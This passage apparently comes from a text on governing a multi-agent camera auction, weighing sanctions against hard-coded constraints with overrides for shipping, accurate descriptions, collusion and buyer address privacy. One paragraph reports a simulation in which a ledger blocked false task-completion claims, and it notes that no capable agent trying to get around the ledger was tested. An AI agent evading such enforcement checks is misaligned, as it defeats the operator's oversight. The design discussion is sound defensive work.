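| Sellers ship within three days | Usually, by refund | Usually, from the carrier's scan | A little | Fairly | Low | Sanction |
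| Descriptions are accurate | Usually, by refund | Often only after a complaint | Yes | Very | High | Sanction |
| Bidders don't collude | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Very | High | Sanction |
| Sellers use a listed carrier | Usually, by compensation | Always, at booking | Sometimes | Not very | Low | Regiment, with an override |
| Only the carrier gets the buyer's address | No | Only on the operator's server | Rarely | Very, with rare exceptions | Low | Regiment, with a strict override |

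The first three rules concern entries in the operator's own records, and agents have little to gain from being free to break them. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested such rules in a simulated mining settlement, where a central ledger checked every attempted action against the state of the world. In one test they replaced the inhabitants' decision-making software with a language model, and in another they planted false information. The ledger never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that a task was complete, and it gave a reason for each refusal. The language model usually gave up a task that another agent had already taken, while the original software, which ignored refusals, retried about 41 times. The study didn't include a capable agent trying to get around the ledger.

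The operator can make payment safer by holding the money until the buyer has had a few days to inspect the camera, so that a mistaken charge is easy to reverse. The answers in the table therefore depend partly on how the system is designed.

The software can't ship the camera itself, so the shipping rule needs a sanction. If the carrier hasn't scanned the parcel after three days, the software can refund the buyer and take a penalty from the seller's deposit. The penalty should roughly match the buyer's loss, as in a levelled-commitment contract. The operator can waive the penalty during a postal strike, since the carrier's announcement proves there was a strike.

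Checking that a description is accurate takes judgement, and inspecting every camera would cost too much. The operator could inspect a random sample and investigate complaints, or pay participants to do some of the checks. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), agents pay a token to act and earn tokens by detecting violations. The designer can make deliberate violations as rare as desired, but not impossible. Some probably have to remain, because agents would earn nothing by checking if nobody cheated. Other agents could spot a photograph copied from another listing, but only somebody who handled the camera would find a scratch on the lens.

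Collusion is harder still to detect, because bidders can agree by telephone. The operator has to infer it from patterns in the bids, and innocent bidders may produce the same patterns. The operator should therefore let bidders appeal before it expels them, and could withhold the money from a suspicious auction in the meantime.

The override for the buyer's address should be strict because nobody can take back information once it has spread. The server should refuse every request for the address except the carrier's, unless two employees approve it. A manufacturer might ask for addresses to warn buyers that a camera's battery can catch fire. Even then, the employees could forward the warning themselves and keep the addresses private.

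The carrier rule is the most likely to be wrong, so its override should be quicker. One employee can approve an unlisted courier, and the seller's deposit covers the buyer's loss if the camera doesn't arrive. The operator should record the outcome of each approved booking. If a courier delivers its first fifty cameras safely, the operator can add it to the list, and sellers will no longer need approval to use it.
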